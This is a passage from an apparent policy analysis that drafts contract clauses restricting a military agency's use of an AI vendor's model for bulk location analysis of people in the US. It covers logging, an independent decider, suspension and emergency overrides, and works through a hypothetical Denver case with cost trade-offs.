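Congress might later order the analysis, and an agency cannot promise to disobey Congress. The government's lawyers could also issue a secret opinion and say that it only explains what the old law always meant. The draft can answer both points:

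> If a later law requires a banned use, the Agency shall carry it out without the System. The Agency may rely on a legal opinion only if it gave the opinion to the Decider before the use.

The first sentence makes clear that the ban limits one product, not the government's powers.

> 4. The ban prevails over every other term, including any permission for "any lawful use".

The General Services Administration's March draft did the opposite. If an agency bought the same model through a reseller on such terms, there could be two contracts, each with a clause giving it precedence. The reseller may have little power to fix this. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI on click-through terms it cannot negotiate.

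The buyer's lawyer has another argument. Hegseth's memorandum ordered officials to include "any lawful use" in AI contracts, and a promise generally does not bind the US government if the official who made it lacked authority. The revised clause therefore adds:

> The licence does not cover any banned use. The Vendor shall supply the System through a reseller or integrator only if the Agency has also accepted the ban in its contract with that reseller or integrator. An official with authority to waive contrary department policy shall sign these clauses.

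### Logs and incident reports

> 5. The System shall log each request and output before releasing the output. An escrow holder independent of both parties shall hold proof of each log entry.

The log can stay on the agency's classified network, so secrecy is not a good reason to object to it. A better objection is that some units need AI on networks with no outside connection, where the vendor can't check the log or suspend access. The Framework would supply those networks only with models built for narrow jobs such as translation, on licences that expire after 12 months. The draft can adopt the same limit. An agency with a copy of the model might still restore the missing abilities, so the Framework requires only that restoring them not be worthwhile.

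> 6. The Agency shall report each breach to the Decider within three working days.

An agency that sees no breach will report nothing. Tillipman suggests process controls that treat incidental outputs about Americans as "regulated events", which would avoid this problem because the duty would not depend on the agency's legal conclusion. The draft can do the same:

> The Agency shall report any output about individuals that comes from bulk data about people in the United States, even if it believes an exception applies. A report is not an admission of breach.

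The log already records the outputs themselves. The report should add what the log cannot show, such as who received a printed list.

### A decider with a clearance and a deadline

> 7. Either party may refer a dispute to the Decider, a person with a security clearance who is independent of both parties. The Decider shall give a binding ruling within ten working days.

The buyer's lawyer has a strong case against this clause. According to *Ch.21*, the arbitration chapter of a federal guide to contract disputes, an agency can use binding arbitration only after its head issues guidance in consultation with the Attorney General. An agency also cannot require a company to accept arbitration to get a contract, so the parties normally agree to arbitrate only after a dispute arises. The chapter lists only two bodies that have issued this guidance for public contracts, the Federal Aviation Administration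 and the Navy. Air Force policy rules out binding arbitration of contract disputes. These rules probably apply to Other Transaction agreements too, so most of the Pentagon could not safely sign this clause without new guidance.

A Navy contract has the easiest route, because *SECNAVINST 5800.15* lets the parties choose a neutral person to make a final and binding award. Other parts of the Pentagon could use a "summary trial with binding decision", in which a judge from a board of contract appeals hears the case informally and can rule at the end of the hearing. The board that handles most Pentagon disputes is part of the Defense Department, though its judges decide cases independently.

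The draft could also give the decider a smaller job:

> The ruling settles only whether the Vendor must supply the disputed use. Either party may still ask a court for money.

The decider would then rule on the vendor's service, not on what the military may do. An agency could still argue that this is arbitration under another name, and a court might agree.

Outsiders already make or advise on secret decisions elsewhere. In Britain, an independent judicial commissioner normally has to approve a minister's interception warrant before it takes effect. An urgent warrant can take effect first, but it lapses unless a commissioner approves it within three working days. The US surveillance court keeps a list of at least five outside experts who are eligible for clearances and can advise it on difficult cases. The parties could look for a decider among people with that kind of experience.

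Security clearances can delay oversight. For part of the period from 2016 to 2018, the EU's overseer of the US Treasury's bank-data searches lacked full clearance, so only SWIFT's overseer could check searches as they happened. The contract should therefore name a decider and two alternates, all cleared before the agency gets access. The Framework relies on a neutral auditor whom both parties accept, so a buyer could stall by rejecting every candidate.

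The clause also needs a remedy for data the agency has already obtained:

> If the Decider finds a breach, the Agency shall delete the output and everything derived from it within five working days.

The fixed deadline matters because agencies tend to keep results. The European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) recommended that the Treasury write down its procedures for reviewing how long it keeps extracted bank data, an issue the Commission had already raised in its previous review.

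### Suspension, refusal and publication

> 8. While a dispute is pending, the Vendor may suspend the analysis of individuals in bulk data about people in the United States, and nothing else.

The military's main fear is losing a system during an operation. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed that risk. The objection succeeds when lives depend on the disputed use, so the draft adds an override:

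> If a general or admiral certifies that the suspension would endanger specific people, the Vendor shall restore access for 72 hours. No search may run until the Decider approves it. A second certificate requires the Decider's consent.

The Framework similarly allows narrower restrictions when a full suspension would put personnel at risk. But the draft lets the vendor act immediately, while the Framework gives the vendor up to 72 hours to suspend service, during which an agency could run thousands of searches.

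> 9. If the Agency refuses to give the Decider the relevant records within five working days, the suspension continues.

If the clause applies when an agency "refuses to give" records, the agency could say that it has not refused and that its lawyers are still reviewing them. Changing the wording to "does not give, for any reason," removes the argument about motive. The agency may redact the names of sources and unrelated operations, and the suspension for missing records ends when the decider receives them. The European Commission treats a supplier's missed deadline in much the same way.

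> 10. The parties shall publish these clauses at signing. Each year they shall publish the number of disputes, breaches, emergency searches, safety certificates and missed deadlines.

The argument over OpenAI's "Mission Models" shows why the text should be public. A Pentagon spokesman told The Intercept that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" did not appear in any "active" contract with the company, which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. Another official promised to explain fully how the department came to release the disputed document, then stopped replying.

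The buyer's lawyer could fairly object that exact numbers might reveal an operation, for example if an agency reported only one emergency search in a year. The parties could instead publish ranges, such as "none", "1 to 9" and "10 or more", six months after the year ends. The clauses themselves describe no operation, so the objection does not apply to them.

### The Denver query, day by day

Suppose the command planning to send troops to Denver has signed the revised clauses. Day 1 is a Monday.

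| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks which phones were outside the courthouse on Saturday and where each one spends the night. He claims the emergency exception and enters "possible violence against troops". The system examines 60,000 phones and lists 1,400. |
| 2 | The decider receives the emergency record and asks what act the command expects, where and when. |
| 3 | The command replies that earlier demonstrations turned violent. The decider tells the vendor only that the record is incomplete. The vendor refers the dispute and suspends this type of analysis. Translation and logistics continue. |
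| 5 | A general certifies that the suspension endangers the troops. Over the next 72 hours, the decider approves two searches about a man who has threatened to shoot soldiers at a named armoury on day 12. The decider rejects a repeat of the courthouse search. |
| 8 | The certificate expires and the suspension resumes. |
| 10 | The command misses the deadline for records because its lawyers are still reviewing them. |
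| 12 | The troops arrive. The command hands over the records with the data broker's name covered. |
| 17 | The decider finds a breach. The search covered more than 1,000 phones in the United States, the output listed individual phones, and the emergency record named no specific act. |
| 24 | The command confirms that it has deleted the list and everything derived from it. The vendor restores access for permitted uses. |

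The decider doesn't have to rule on whether the planner "deliberately" tracked anyone or whether one query is "monitoring". The vendor has to win two disputed points instead of the four in OpenAI's March text. If its chance is 95% on the count of phones and 80% on the emergency exception, its chance of winning both is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, compared with roughly 41% under the March text. Suspending would then make sense for the vendor even if it would lose three times as much from a wrongful suspension as it would gain from stopping a real breach.

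The clause still fails to protect the demonstrators on the first day, because the planner has the list within seconds and the vendor acts two days later. If officers have already questioned people at home, deleting the list will not undo that. To prevent this, the decider would have to approve every emergency search in advance, and in a real emergency people could die during the delay.

### What the ban costs the buyer

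The agency loses some useful searches altogether. An investigator who knows where a crime took place but not who committed it could not use the model to search everyone's location records unless someone was in immediate danger.

The agency also loses access when the vendor wrongly suspends an analysis. If the vendor suspends this type of analysis five times a year and is wrong in 24% of cases, the agency would face 1.2 wrongful suspensions a year. Each would last 14 days, from referral to ruling, so the agency would lose access for about 17 days a year.

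The agency also takes a disclosure risk, since each decider, alternate and escrow employee is another person who could leak a secret.

The most serious drawback is that the vendor can cut off part of the system during an operation. A software error could suspend too much of the system, and an attacker who gained control of the mechanism could do so on purpose. The safety certificate helps only if someone can restore access quickly. A commander can prepare by keeping a second vendor's model ready, but if that vendor has not accepted the ban, the agency can also use that model to run the forbidden search.

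### A weaker version

A vendor should decide before negotiations which terms it can give up. The Framework includes less important provisions meant to be traded away, such as a right for the reviewers to take their concerns to the board of Google's parent company.

| Stronger term | What the buyer might accept | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decider | The Pentagon's inspector general | A binding ruling, and protection from a secretary who can block the investigation |
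| Immediate suspension | Suspension after ten working days' notice | The chance to stop further searches while they still matter |
| Public numbers | Numbers sent to congressional committees | Outside pressure, and a warning to other vendors |
| Limit of 1,000 people | Limit of 10,000 people | Protection for people in smaller groups, including most demonstrations |

The inspector general is the most plausible concession. But an inspector general can only recommend that the department stop, so an effective finding would be less likely.

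The earlier formula suggests that the log matters more than the choice of decider. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the buyer gains 10 from a violation. If the log gives a 90% chance of detection and the inspector general gives a 30% chance of an effective finding, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 100, or 27, which is enough to deter the buyer. With the independent decider, the chance of an effective finding rises to 76%, but if the chance of detection is only 5%, the expected penalty is 3.8, which is less than the buyer's gain.

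That advantage disappears if the secretary blocks the investigation, because there will then be no finding. A vendor that accepts the inspector general should therefore keep the term from the stronger version that lets it suspend the disputed use if the inspector general has not reported within 30 days, for any reason. The suspension may last until a report arrives.
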